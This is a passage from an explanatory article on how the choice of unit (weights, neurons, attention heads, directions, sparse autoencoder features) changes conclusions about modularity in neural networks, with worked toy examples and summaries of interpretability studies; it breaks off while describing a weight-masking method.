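# How the Unit of Analysis Changes Conclusions About Neural Network Modularity

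## What is a module, and what can serve as a unit?

Modularity in a neural network is the degree to which the trained network divides into parts with separate jobs. A neural network takes in numbers that encode an input and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights and passes on the results, called activations. The last layer produces an output, such as a predicted word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody assigns jobs to particular parts, so researchers have to take measurements to find out whether the trained network has parts with separate jobs.

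Modularity matters in practice because engineers can analyse, debug and recombine the parts of a modular system one at a time, as Lange, Rolnick and Kording note in *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022). If a language model kept its knowledge of dangerous viruses in a separate module, a developer could delete that module and the model would still help with biology homework. If the model used the same parts for both, deleting them would also make it worse at helping with homework.

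The unit of analysis is the kind of part that researchers count, compare or remove. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has at least six kinds of part that could serve as the unit.

### One token through one layer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its dimensions are small. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", we can follow the last token, "is", through one of the model's twelve layers, leaving aside some normalisation steps and constant terms.

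The model first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for the token. This vector starts the residual stream, the running sum that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it.

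The attention heads come next, twelve of them in each layer. Heads move information between tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is an attention weight, a positive number that sets how much position $j$ contributes. The matrix $W_V$ reduces the 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ expands them back to 768. A head with a large attention weight on "France" would copy something about France into the stream at "is". The twelve heads run in parallel and the layer adds up their outputs, so each head's contribution can be separated from the others. This makes the head a natural unit, though its 64 dimensions are enough for it to perform more than one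 function.

The stream then passes through the layer's MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron):

$$n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

The index $u$ runs over the block's 3,072 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the stream by its own input weights and sums the products. The function $g$ leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Its output, $n_u$, is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the neuron's output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$ the block adds to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for these values. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any single coordinate of any activation vector, so the neurons in two papers may not be the same objects. Unless a study specifies otherwise, a transformer's "neuron" below has the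 narrower sense, and "component" means a whole attention head or a whole MLP block.

Unlike the four units above (weights, neurons, heads and MLP blocks), a direction does not appear in the model's code. It is a weighted combination of coordinates, such as 0.6 times the first number in the residual stream minus 0.8 times the second, and a set of directions spans a subspace. Directions matter because the residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A basis is a choice of axes for writing an activation vector. There is more reason to treat neurons as a meaningful basis, since $g$ acts on each of them separately, and Ferrando and colleagues take this as a reason to expect single neurons to mean something on their own.

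### Why researchers look past the neuron

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic, an AI company, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that fetch web pages) and Korean text. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a similar case in a vision model, where one neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone can tell, no common thread links all three.

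Switching off the first of those neurons to remove Korean also affects citations. The network will therefore look entangled at the level of neurons, however it is organised at other levels.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is Korean") than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as only a few features are active on any one input. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, because features whose directions do not overlap at all will still spread across many neurons if those directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes.

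If the features lie along unknown directions, someone has to find them, and there are infinitely many directions to try. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for the search. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Mueller and colleagues give its basic form in two equations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

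$$\hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

The first line, the encoder, turns $h$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ by summing the columns of $W_d$, each multiplied by its entry in $f$. An SAE feature is one entry of this dictionary. It has a direction (column $i$ of $W_d$) and an activation on each input ($f_i$).

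Accurate rebuilding is not enough to pin the dictionary down. With more features than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same vector, most of them useless to a reader. The usual training objective therefore adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

In the standard set-up the columns of $W_d$ keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could make the penalty vanish by shrinking $f$ and stretching the columns. With the lengths fixed, activating a feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. For a single feature of length one, if $h$ contains an amount $a$ of its direction, the best activation is the $f$ that minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$. That is $a - \lambda/2$ when $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. So the penalty removes small contributions and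 makes large ones slightly too small. A higher $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions.

Anthropic used this approach to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones that respond to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as much more interpretable. The experimenters chose the number of features, and choosing fewer gave a coarser view of the same layer. Unlike attention heads, SAE features therefore do not form a fixed set, and researchers dispute whether they are the network's own parts.

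### What each unit is good for

Mueller and colleagues surveyed research on the internals of language models and grouped the studies by the unit each one used, whereas earlier surveys had grouped them by method. They judge a unit mainly by whether it allows explanations with four properties: sparsity (using little of the network), generality (covering a wide range of inputs), selectivity (capturing the behaviour in question and as little else as possible), and faithfulness (matching what the model computes). Small units tend to do better on sparsity and selectivity, and large ones on generality and ease of search. The table gives their main judgements, with weights added for comparison.

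| Unit | Number in one layer of GPT-2 small | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | about 7.1 million | It is what training adjusts | One weight means little by itself |
| Neuron | 3,072 | Part of the model; researchers can test each in turn | Often polysemantic |
| Attention head | 12 | Few in number; tracks relations between tokens | Almost always polysemantic; other heads may compensate for its loss |
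| MLP block | 1 | Quick to test | Too coarse to show how it encodes anything |
| Direction or subspace | infinitely many | Can match a concept that spans many neurons | The search may turn up something the model does not use |
| SAE feature | set by the experimenter | Usually easier to interpret than a neuron | Imperfect reconstruction; varies with the training run |

Groups of neurons can also serve as units, but 3,072 neurons form $2^{3072} - 1$ possible groups, far too many to test. Mueller and colleagues add that a bigger group does not remove polysemanticity if the concepts lie along directions that don't align with individual neurons. At the other extreme, everything passes through a whole layer's output. Replacing it with the output from another input has the same effect as changing the input, so an experimenter learns nothing about separate parts.

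### Three tests that share a name

Choosing a unit settles only half the matter, because researchers use "modularity" for at least three different measurements.

Structural modularity concerns the wiring. A network has it if its units form groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between. A standard score from network science, $Q$, makes this exact:

$$Q = \sum_c \left( e_c - a_c^2 \right)$$

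For each group $c$, $e_c$ is the share of all connection strength that lies inside the group, and $a_c$ is the share that attaches to the group's units. The squared term, $a_c^2$, is the share expected inside the group by chance. Two equal groups with no connections between them score $1 - (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5$. The score falls to 0.3 if a fifth of the connection strength runs between them, and to zero if half of it does.

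An analyst can compute such a score from the weights alone, without choosing any tasks. The score shows that the wiring would allow a division of labour, but not that one exists. Lange and colleagues cite an experiment by Béna and Goodman (2021) in which even extremely sparse connections between modules did not always produce separate functions. Dense wiring does not rule out separate functions either, because distinct functions may need to exchange a lot of information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to work out where it is.

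Units co-activate when they are active on the same inputs. Lange and colleagues measured co-activation for each pair of units in a layer as the absolute covariance of their activations across a dataset, then looked for the grouping with the highest $Q$. Units grouped this way have similar responses, but the groups may reflect the data more than the network. If all the French text in a dataset were recipes, units for French and units for cooking would be grouped together. Two units can also respond to the same inputs while later layers use them for different purposes or ignore one of them.

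The same authors tested how much this matters in simple fully connected networks. They grouped units by two measures of how the units respond to inputs, including covariance, and by two measures of how changes in the units affect the output or the error. Measures of the same type usually produced similar groups, but there was little agreement between the two types. These networks were much smaller and simpler than a language model, but the results show that grouping units by their responses can produce different modules from grouping them by their effects, even within one layer.

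Functional modularity, in the strict sense, concerns what fails when units are removed, though Lange and colleagues also use the term to cover co-activation. The experimenter ablates a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and compares some score, such as the probability of the right answer, before and after. The target is often a circuit, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines as the path through a model's heads and MLPs that computes some behaviour. Other researchers build circuits from neurons or SAE features.

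The strictest of the tests is the double dissociation, in which removing each of two groups impairs a different task and spares the other. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients with brain injuries. Suppose that removing group 1 cuts a model's arithmetic from 90% correct to 30% and leaves its translation intact. Group 1 may be an arithmetic module, or arithmetic may just be fragile, so that any damage of that size would impair it first. If removing group 2 ruins translation and spares arithmetic, fragility is largely ruled out as the explanation, because no single ranking of tasks by fragility can produce both results.

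Removal tests also have limits. When one attention head is removed, others sometimes compensate, so a removal with no visible effect does not prove that the head was idle. Mueller and colleagues warn that which units appear important will depend on whether the removed values are replaced with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. Researchers can also call an ability "spared" only if they thought to test it. Selectivity is the criterion closest to modularity, yet Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers seldom measure it because they assume, without checking, that a small and faithful circuit will be selective. But a circuit that is essential to one task can also be essential to many others.

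A modularity score needs a baseline, such as the score for the same weights in shuffled order, because a search for the best grouping will find a positive $Q$ even in a random network. Training choices also affect the score. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly raised their modularity scores. With ablation, the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. If removing fifty neurons ruins arithmetic but removing fifty random neurons does not, the first group seems specialized for arithmetic. The evidence for that is much weaker if removing the translation circuit ruins arithmetic just as thoroughly.

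A conclusion that a network is "modular" or "entangled" therefore applies to a particular unit, test and baseline. One team might cluster a model's weights, compare the clustering score with that of shuffled weights, and report modules. Another might remove attention heads from the same model, compare the damage with that from removing other tasks' circuits, and report no modules. Both can be right because they measured different things.

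## How can the same network be modular in one set of axes and entangled in another?

Two experimenters can run the same ablation test on the same layer and get opposite results if they describe its activations in different axes. This can happen even in a layer with two neurons.

### Two signals in two neurons

Suppose a layer carries two independent signals, $a$ and $b$, which serve two different functions. Each neuron carries a mixture of both:

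$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

The next layer can recover both signals exactly. It reads $a$ as $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ as $(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$.

If an experimenter sets $h_1$ to zero, the readout of $a$ becomes $(a-b)/2$ and the readout of $b$ becomes $(b-a)/2$. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the next layer reads 1 and −1 instead of 3 and 1. Setting $h_2$ to zero makes both readouts $(a+b)/2$, which is 2 in this case. Removing either neuron causes equally large errors in both readouts. An experimenter who studied only single neurons would therefore find no dissociation and conclude that the layer is entangled.

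Now take the direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The amount of $h$ that lies along $u$ is $h \cdot u = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$, which is exactly $a$. To project out a direction is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$h - (h\cdot u)\,u = \left(\frac{b}{\sqrt2},\; -\frac{b}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The readout of $a$ is now zero and the readout of $b$ is still exactly $b$. Projecting out $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ deletes $b$ and leaves $a$ exact. This is a perfect double dissociation in the same layer where the neurons showed none. The layer has two modules, at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) look for such modules in real networks by training a rotation to separate two functions.

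Grouping the neurons by co-activation would not reveal the modules either. The covariance of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is half the difference between the variances of $a$ and $b$, so it is zero when the two signals have equal variance. The neurons would then look unrelated, although each function needs both.

A change of axes can hide modules as well as reveal them. If $h_1$ carried only $a$ and $h_2$ only $b$, removing individual neurons would dissociate the two tasks perfectly, but removing the diagonal directions would not dissociate them at all. However, no change of axes can separate two functions that depend on the same signal. If both tasks use only $a$, deleting $a$ ruins both.

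### Three features in two dimensions

In the first example, each signal can have a direction at right angles to the other because there are as many dimensions as signals. In superposition, the features outnumber the dimensions, so no rotation can put them all at right angles to one another.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when superposition appears. Each network receives a list of features $x$, squeezes it into a shorter vector $h$, and tries to rebuild the list:

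$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the network's direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is now a vector of constants. When the network had five features and two dimensions, and most features were active in the inputs, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, it kept extra ones and let their directions overlap. The directions of five equally important features formed a regular pentagon. Storing extra features this way never helps in a network without the ReLU, because the ReLU removes much of the interference.

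For three features of equal importance and sparsity, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the constants $b$ are zero and only feature 2 is active, with a value of 1. Then $h = W_2$, and multiplying by $W^\top$ gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network reconstructs the input perfectly. The network makes errors when two features are active together. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, it outputs 0.5 for each.

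An experimenter can remove feature 1 in two ways. One is to project out $W_1$, which here means setting the first coordinate of $h$ to zero on every input. The other is to subtract only feature 1's current contribution, $x_1 W_1$, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The table gives the readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 after the ReLU.

| Active features | Before removal | After projecting out $W_1$ | After subtracting $x_1W_1$ |
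|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

Both methods remove feature 1, but projection also damages the other two. It cuts feature 2 from 1 to 0.75 when feature 2 is active alone. When features 2 and 3 are active together, it erases both, because their directions add up to $(-1, 0)$, which lies entirely along $W_1$. Subtraction does no harm in either case, and when features 1 and 2 are both active, it helps feature 2 by removing interference from feature 1.

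The features look entangled to someone who projects out directions and separable to someone who switches features off. A direction and an SAE feature therefore count as different units, even when the SAE has found exactly the right direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that, in superposition, knowing a feature's direction isn't enough to remove that feature and nothing else.

If two features have directions of length one with dot product $c$, projecting out the first direction reduces the second feature's own readout by a fraction $c^2$. In the triangle, $c$ is −0.5, which gives the loss of a quarter. Overlaps can be much smaller in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, and an overlap of 0.1 reduces the readout by only 1%. But projecting out fifty directions at right angles to one another, each with an overlap of 0.1 with some other feature, would halve that feature's readout.

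The damage may also occur in unexpected places. In the toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to have directions at right angles to each other, while features that never occurred together were more likely to overlap. If large models behave the same way, projecting out a virology feature could harm something unrelated to biology, and a developer who tested only related subjects would miss it. Elhage and colleagues are much less sure that these geometric results hold in real networks than that superposition occurs in them.

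Subtraction is also difficult because the experimenter has to know $x_1$ but can observe only $h$. In the triangle, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \cdot h)$ is an obvious estimate of $x_1$. It is correct in three of the table's four rows, but when features 1 and 2 are both active it gives 0.5 instead of 1, so subtracting it would leave half of feature 1's contribution in place. An SAE's encoder makes the same kind of estimate with trained weights, so switching off an SAE feature leaves some of it behind if the estimate is too low and removes too much if it is too high.

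### Which axes matter to the network

The experimenter chose the axes in both examples. That choice is arbitrary in some parts of a transformer, because the network would compute the same thing in any axes, but in other parts the architecture singles out one set.

Suppose one linear map, $A$, feeds straight into another, $B$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BAx = (BM^{-1})(MA)x$$

Replacing the weights $A$ and $B$ with $MA$ and $BM^{-1}$ leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but may change every number between the two maps. This applies to the 64 numbers between $W_V$ and $W_O$ in an attention head, because only the product of those two matrices affects the output. The division into heads is not arbitrary, however, because each head has its own attention weights. A modularity score based on single coordinates in such a space could differ between two networks that do the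 same computation, because the choice of coordinates within the space is arbitrary.

An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately, removes most of this freedom. For example, ReLU turns the vector $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If the vector is first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, it becomes $(0,-1.41)$, which ReLU turns into $(0,0)$, and rotating back cannot recover the lost 1. Reordering the neurons is still harmless. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) relies on this in a proof about transformers, where a rotation of the residual stream passes through attention intact, but only a reordering does so inside the MLP block.

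Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the architecture makes it special. The neurons in an MLP form such a basis, but features do not always align with it. The researchers trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were often active, each neuron represented a single feature. When the features were rare enough, the networks represented more features than they had neurons, and the neurons became polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several features. At intermediate levels, many neurons represented only one feature and a minority were highly polysemantic. The neurons formed a privileged basis in every case, so a privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron represents only one feature.

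The nonlinearity makes neurons special only in how the MLP block produces its activations. A linear map follows, so later layers receive weighted sums of the neurons' values and never the separate values. It is therefore reasonable to remove either a set of neurons or a direction that runs across them from an MLP block, and the two removals can give different results for the same reason as in the first example.

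### The residual stream

The residual stream's axes are also arbitrary in principle, but normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each block, could make some of them special. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that RMSNorm therefore leaves the freedom to rotate the stream intact. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, but engineers can move those scales into the next weight matrix. The same freedom does not extend to stretching the stream, because stretching changes lengths.

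GPT-2 uses an older method, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a test that rotated random 64-dimensional vectors, normalised them and rotated them back. The largest discrepancy was about two millionths with RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 with LayerNorm. However, the subtraction singles out only one direction, not each of GPT-2 small's 768 axes, and *SliceGPT* gives a way to convert a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm one.

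Trained models nevertheless treat some stream coordinates differently from others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would be spread over all the coordinates, and no small group would stand out. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when the data contain extreme values. The stream's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same activations at random.

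LayerNorm was not the cause, since the extreme values remained when the team trained a model with a version of RMSNorm. The model also did not need those axes to work. Randomly rotating all the weights of the RMSNorm model changed its accuracy by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. Models trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers performed just as well, and their streams did not have these extreme values.

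The main suspected cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its results depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues had not proved this when they published. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the difference with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain gradient descent would produce the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam would not. Engineers can also remove the outliers after training, as *QuaRot* (2024) does by rotating the finished model so that its numbers can be stored in four bits each without large rounding errors.

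If a single coordinate of the residual stream responds to unrelated things, that is poor evidence that the model is entangled, because an equivalent model could have quite different coordinates. The same applies to the output of an MLP block, which is written in the stream's coordinates. This is probably why *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits about 100 times smaller with MLP activations than with MLP outputs.

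### Sparse activity and sparse interaction

Even if an SAE has found good features, with only a few active at a time, the network may not be modular in those features. Structural modularity requires few connections between groups of features, and a feature that is rarely active can still interact with almost all the others.

One example is a layer that adds two digits and keeps the last digit of the sum. It has twenty input features, such as "the first digit is 3" and "the second digit is 4", and ten output features, such as "the answer ends in 7". Each sum activates only two input features and one output feature. Yet every input feature affects every output feature, because a first digit of 3 can lead to any final digit, depending on the second. All 200 possible links exist, so the features can't be sorted into groups with few links between them.

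Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measured interactions of this kind in language models from the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained one SAE on the input of an MLP block and another on its output. For each pair of features they computed

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial f^{\text{in}}_j}$$

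Each entry in the Jacobian is the rate at which output feature $i$ changes as input feature $j$ changes. The SAEs allowed 32 active input features and 32 active output features per token, so up to 1,024 pairs could interact. With ordinary SAEs, the links between active features were dense.

The team then trained new pairs of SAEs with an extra penalty on the sizes of the $J_{ij}$. A moderate penalty sharply reduced the number of large interactions, while the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as before and their features scored about the same for interpretability. Two dictionaries with the same number of active features can therefore describe the same MLP block about equally well but differ greatly in how many large interactions they have. This means at least some of the entanglement between ordinary SAE features comes from the choice of dictionary rather than the block.

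There is some evidence that the sparser links reflect what the models learned. When Farnik and colleagues repeated the measurements on models whose weights they had reset to random values, the interactions were denser. The gap between trained and random models was fairly small for ordinary SAEs and much larger for the new SAEs. Because $J_{ij}$ describes only the effect of a tiny change, the researchers also tested a larger one. They reduced input features by 1, when a typical active value was 2.5, and $J_{ij}$ predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs.

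The study covered single MLP blocks, though, and it counted links without looking for groups among them. A network with few links could still have them scattered evenly across its features, which would make it sparse but not modular.

Superposition creates a further problem for anyone who looks for modules in the connections between features. In the triangle network the task is to copy each feature to its own output, so three links would be enough. The connections the network actually has are

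$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The six unwanted links that have appeared are together as strong as the three useful ones. If we group each feature's input with its output and use the sizes of these numbers as connection strengths, the modularity score $Q$ is 0.17, compared with 0.67 without the unwanted links. Yet when only one feature is active at a time, the ReLU cancels the unwanted links and the network copies each feature without error. The network's wiring is therefore only weakly modular, even though it treats the three features fully independently on those inputs.

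Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such links interference weights. The network gains nothing from them, but they affect its output. One experiment used a target that was modular by design, with 128 features in eight groups and links only inside the groups. The network had to represent all the features in 16 dimensions. After training, the interference weights overlapped in size with the useful ones, so discarding the small weights would not recover the eight groups. One reliable way to tell the two kinds of weight apart is to delete each link in turn and see whether the network performs worse, but the number of links grows with the square of the number of features. The paper describes the work as preliminary. If large models resemble this toy model, they could have well-separated groups of features that nobody would find by inspecting the weights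 between them.

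## Do a network's weights fall into modules?

A study of modularity "at the level of the weights" may use any of three methods, each with a different unit. The oldest treats weights as connection strengths and looks for modules made of neurons. Another tests whether a given task needs each individual weight. The most recent expresses the weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which can extend across every weight in a layer.

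### Weights as connections between neurons

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues turned image classifiers into graphs. Each neuron, input pixel and output became a node. The strength of the link between two neurons in neighbouring layers was the absolute value of the weight between them. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node was a channel, the output of one filter.

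To score a division of the graph into $k$ groups, the researchers used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$. The denominator is the sum, over the group's neurons, of the strength of all their links. Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside, so a low n-cut means a modular network. If two equal groups each have a fifth of their connection strength leading to the other, the n-cut is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The denominator also prevents trivial cuts from getting a low n-cut. Cutting off a single neuron with weak links removes little connection strength, but all of that neuron's connection strength leads outside, so it adds 1 to the n-cut.

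Checking every division would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not always the best one. Let $A$ be the matrix of link strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. The algorithm computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $I - D^{-1}A$ with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each neuron's entries in these eigenvectors give it $k$ coordinates, and a standard clustering routine then groups neurons with similar coordinates. If the graph consisted of $k$ separate pieces, all the neurons in a piece would have the same coordinates, and adding weak links between the pieces would make those coordinates differ slightly.

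As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated this 50 times. If a trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions, its low n-cut is due to the arrangement of its weights as well as their sizes.

The table gives some of their results with twelve groups. The fully connected networks and the small convolutional ones learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The VGG networks, larger convolutional networks, learned to classify small colour photographs. Pruning gradually removed up to 90% of the weights late in training. The L1 penalty adds the weights' absolute values to the training loss, which pushes many of them towards zero.

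| Network and training | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
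| VGG, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the fully connected networks by more than 1, but it lowered the n-cut of their shuffled versions almost as much, so most of the apparent gain in modularity came from having fewer weights. Dropout had a larger effect on how the weights were arranged, widening the n-cut gap between pruned networks and their shuffled versions from 0.3 to 0.9. This is surprising because dropout should encourage each neuron to draw on many others in case some are switched off.

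The convolutional results were much less consistent. Pruned small networks never beat their shuffles, and the VGG networks did so reliably only with both dropout and pruning. The team also tested six larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Every one beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but by only about 1% to 7%. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with an average of 4.185 after shuffling. The shuffled scores varied by only about 0.001, so the difference is real, though very small.

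Even the fully connected networks were far from cleanly divided. An n-cut of 8.35 across twelve groups means that, on average, 70% of a group's connection strength leads outside it, compared with about 86% in an untrained network. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffles and described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

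The clusters seem to come from learning, not just from running the training algorithm. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When there were only 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions.

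It is less clear that the clusters correspond to separate jobs. In one test, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could therefore process each half separately before combining the results. After pruning, these networks were more clusterable than their shuffled versions by 0.72, compared with a gap of 0.11 for networks that saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. With pictures of clothing, however, the gap was about the same in both conditions. The team also trained networks on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines, expecting different parts of the network to specialise in each. These networks were more clusterable than those trained on digits alone but less so than those trained on lines alone, which the researchers had not expected.

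The result also depends on the number of groups. It was similar with four, seven, ten and twelve groups, but with two groups none of the networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles. This may be because the best way to split a layered network in two is to separate early layers from late ones. Shuffling weights within layers doesn't change the score of that split, so the shuffled networks would score just as well.

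Because the nodes of the graph are neurons, the n-cut also depends on the neuron axes. Suppose the inputs and outputs of the two-neuron layer from the previous section are the signals $a$ and $b$, while each hidden neuron carries a mixture of both. All eight links then have the same strength, and the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1, with half of each group's connection strength going to the other group. If we rotate the hidden layer so that one neuron carries $a$ and the other $b$, the graph splits into two separate chains and the n-cut falls to zero, although the network still computes the same thing. This objection is weaker for the hidden layers that Filan and colleagues studied than for a transformer's residual stream, because those hidden layers are nonlinear. But a cluster of polysemantic neurons could still serve many unrelated functions.

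Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how well groups in the wiring predict separate functions. They built a network from two subnetworks of 100 neurons and showed each one a different digit. The network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd, both even, or one of each. Each subnetwork could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other only that digit's parity. The researchers varied the number of links between the subnetworks from one in each direction to all 10,000.

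They measured specialisation in three ways, and two of the measures began to rise only when fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible links were present. The modularity score $Q$ was then above 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. The third measure, based on weight masks, rose earlier but stayed fairly low until $Q$ passed 0.4. At a $Q$ of 0.35, when about 15% of all connections ran between the subnetworks, the subnetworks showed little or no specialisation. In Filan and colleagues' pruned networks with dropout, 70% of connections ran between groups, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because twelve groups have more boundaries than two. The digit task also required the subnetworks to exchange very little information, and tasks that need more communication might give a different threshold. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer separate functions from a moderately clustered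 graph.

### Which weights does a task need?

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber argued that neurons are the wrong unit because they are like wires. Signals for two tasks can pass through the same neuron even when entirely different weights are used to compute them. The team therefore treated each weight as a unit and defined a module as the set of weights needed for a task.

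To find that set, they trained a network on all its tasks, froze the weights, and then trained a mask on one task. Weight $i$ has a score $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping it:

$$P(\text{keep weight } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

At each step, the procedure draws a random mask from these probabilities, runs the masked network on the task and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss

$$\text{task loss} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

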